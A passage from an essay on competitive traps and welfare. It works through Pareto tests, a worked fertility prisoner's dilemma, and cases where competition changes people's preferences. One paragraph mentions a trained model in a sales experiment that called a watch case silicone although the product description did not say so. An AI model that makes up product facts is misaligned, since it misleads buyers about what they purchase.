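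Selection models have the same difficulty. In Wilberg's population, the average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as defectors replace cooperators, but a defector born at the end may owe its existence to that process. Besides, payoffs in the replicator equation measure how fast each type reproduces, so a lower average means slower growth, which isn't in itself a loss to any individual. Showing that life has got worse requires a separate measure of welfare.

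One way to keep the Pareto test in some of these cases is to apply it to the people behind the competitors. If ruthless firms replace generous ones, the firms change, but over a few years the owners, workers and customers are mostly the same people. We can ask whether all of them would prefer an economy with the old firms.

The other repair is to compare outcomes only for the people alive when the choice is made. Suppose 100 couples live on land that will yield 1,000 units of food, which all their children will share equally. Each couple can have one child or two, and their payoff is the total food their children get, minus 4 units per child for the effort of raising them. If every couple has one child, each couple's payoff is 10 − 4 = 6. If one couple has two, their children get 2/101 of the food, and the couple's payoff is 19.8 − 8 = 11.8. If every couple has two, each couple's children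 again get 10 units in total, but the payoff is only 10 − 8 = 2. A couple who had one child while all the others had two would get about 1.

The parents are in a prisoner's dilemma, and showing this doesn't require weighing existence against nonexistence. But the conclusion that everyone is worse off applies only to the parents. The hundred second children, if their lives are worth living, may be glad that their parents couldn't agree. Anyone who wants to include them, or to compare populations over many generations, has to state how much weight to give to lives that occur in only one outcome.

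### When competition changes what people want

Even if the individuals stay the same, their preferences may not. Suppose colleagues compete for promotion by working longer hours. At first all of them would prefer everyone to go home earlier. After ten years, they have given up their hobbies, most of their friends are at work, and they would be bored with shorter hours. In the table below, 2 marks the outcome they prefer and 1 the other:

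| | Everyone works short hours | Everyone works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences after years of short hours | 2 | 1 |
| Preferences after years of long hours | 1 | 2 |

Long hours are a trap by these people's original preferences, but not by their new ones. If the competition had never started, the same people would be happy with short hours, so they would prefer whichever way of life they ended up with. We can't settle the matter by comparing how satisfied the two groups are, because the numbers only rank outcomes within each row.

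The values that evolution gave us raise the same question over a longer period. El and Zou suggest that language models could also change what people like as they get better at producing it. They think this could help people flourish, but could also weaken their autonomy in ways that are hard to notice. In such a market, audiences' growing preference for the models' messages wouldn't show that the audiences were better off.

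It helps to separate changed preferences from false beliefs. One of the trained models in the sales experiment described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer who chooses the case for that reason may have the same preferences as before but be wrong about what the case is made of. We can judge such a purchase by what the buyer would choose if they knew the facts. That test doesn't help with the colleagues who have come to like long hours, because they may not be wrong about anything.

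A cautious rule would count an outcome as a trap only if everyone would prefer the same alternative under both their earlier and their later preferences. Long hours would count if the colleagues still resented them after ten years, but not if they had come to enjoy them. This rule avoids choosing between the two sets of preferences, but it would miss some cases that seem clear.

If parents in Alexander's country of electric shocks taught their children to admire the daily shocks, then after a few generations nobody would want to stop. The rule would then no longer count this as a trap, because the first citizens wanted the shocks to end but their descendants wouldn't. To avoid this, we could disregard preferences that people would give up if they understood how they had acquired them. That seems sensible for the shocks, but the same test might also exclude many ordinary tastes, and we can't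 tell from the payoffs which preferences to disregard.
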